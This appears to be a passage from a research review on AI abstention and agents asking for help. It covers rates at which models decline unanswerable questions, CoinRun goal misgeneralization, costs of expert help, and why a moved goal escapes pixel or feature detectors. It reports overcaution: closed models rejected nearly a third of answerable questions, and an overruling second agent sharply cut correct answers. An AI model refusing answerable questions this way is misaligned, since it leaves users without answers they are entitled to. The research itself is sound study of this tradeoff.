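|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The closed models identified nearly all the unanswerable questions when asked, but they also rejected almost a third of the answerable ones. A simple measurement inside one small model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even while the model was answering normally. After extra training on this distinction, the model correctly decided whether to answer 86% of the time, up from 57%. The difficulty seems to be in using the information rather than extracting it, as with the extra legs that a classifier could detect in a model's image features.

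Making a model abstain more often can reduce the number of answerable questions it gets right. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on exam questions, about half of which they had made unanswerable, for instance by hiding part of a diagram. With a standard prompt, the model abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable questions. A prompt that described consequences for wrong answers raised this rate to 41.7%, with almost no loss on the answerable questions. Adding a second agent that could overrule the answer raised the rate to 82.9%, but the share of answerable questions that the system got right fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

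Whether the second agent is worth having depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, it helps only when the share $p$ of unanswerable questions satisfies

$$38.2(1-p)+82.9p>60.7(1-p)+1.2p,$$

which means $p$ must be above about 22%. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, the agent looks like a great improvement. In ordinary use it could easily make things worse.

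These percentages are dated because much stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the need for more than one signal may last longer. Hasanov and colleagues adjusted features linked to abstention inside an older open model. The adjustment worked best when the question did not fit the image, but ordinary uncertainty scores remained competitive when the correct answer was missing from the options.

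### Agents that ask for help

After detecting an unfamiliar input, an agent still has to decide what to do. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) considers agents that learn from pixels and then control a robot whose torso has a different mass. Distance from the training data can reveal the change, but not which movement to correct or by how much. The Waymo car that detected deep water but only slowed down had a similar problem.

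An agent that can ask an expert for help doesn't need to work out a correction itself. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the far right and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever that agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next move.

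Help raised the agent's score even when the agent rarely asked for it. But an agent that asked when it was uncertain did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. Asking at random times worked better for the same number of requests, probably because some of the help arrived before the mistake. A separate novelty detector, applied to the agent's internal features, did only as well as asking at random.

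The researchers measured performance at each rate of asking but did not set a price for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, added one. For each step on which the expert acts, the score becomes

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the cost of help. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so $\bar R$ is 0.2, and the agent earns 6 points alone. With $\alpha=0.5$, each request costs 0.1. Asking on every step yields 10 - 5 = 5 points, which is worse than never asking. Ten requests cost 1 point, so they pay off only if they raise the agent's reward above 7. With $\alpha=1$, an agent that always asks ends up with about zero.

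Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games played from pixels. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, did surprisingly well. Confidence scores clearly beat the novelty detector in 10 environments. In 10 environments, not necessarily the same ones, a policy trained to ask for help in the test environment itself did much better than the best practical method, so there were good moments to ask.

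Asking for help too late is especially harmful when a mistake cannot be undone. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore has the agent ask its mentor before making a move if the current state is more than a set distance from every state in which the mentor has already recommended that move. The agent asks constantly if this distance is too small and misses real changes if it is too large.

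### Why a moved goal is hard to detect

Pixel distance would not be much use for detecting a moved coin in CoinRun. Suppose the coin covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a frame. Moving it changes at most 32 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, while a new background can change most of the image. A threshold strict enough to flag the moved coin would also flag almost every harmless new level. The coin, the ground and the ledges are also familiar, so a detector that looks for missing features could flag only the absence of the wall that used to stand beside the coin.

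The agent's internal features may contain even less. If they are the same for a frame with a moved coin, $x'$, as for some ordinary frame, $x$, then any detector $g$ that reads only those features $\phi$ must give both frames the same score:

$$\phi(x')=\phi(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(\phi(x'))=g(\phi(x)).$$

No choice of detector can get around this.

Trinh and colleagues found evidence of something close to this. They trained two controllers in the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The controller that received the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, and apparently could not detect the coin itself. An agent that does not represent the coin gets its first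 clear sign of trouble when it reaches the wall and the level does not end.

An image-only detector cannot pick up a change of goal that leaves the picture the same, such as a new requirement that Frostbite's player touch every floe exactly once. Evidence of the change has to come from an instruction, a reward or a person.

Training on reward may partly explain why the coin disappears from the agent's features. During training, going right earned the full reward, so the agent could earn it without representing the coin separately. A network trained without reward to predict the next frame would have had to draw the coin and might have kept track of it. But a 16-pixel coin adds little to the prediction error, so such a network could have ignored it too. Trinh and colleagues tested only agents trained on reward.
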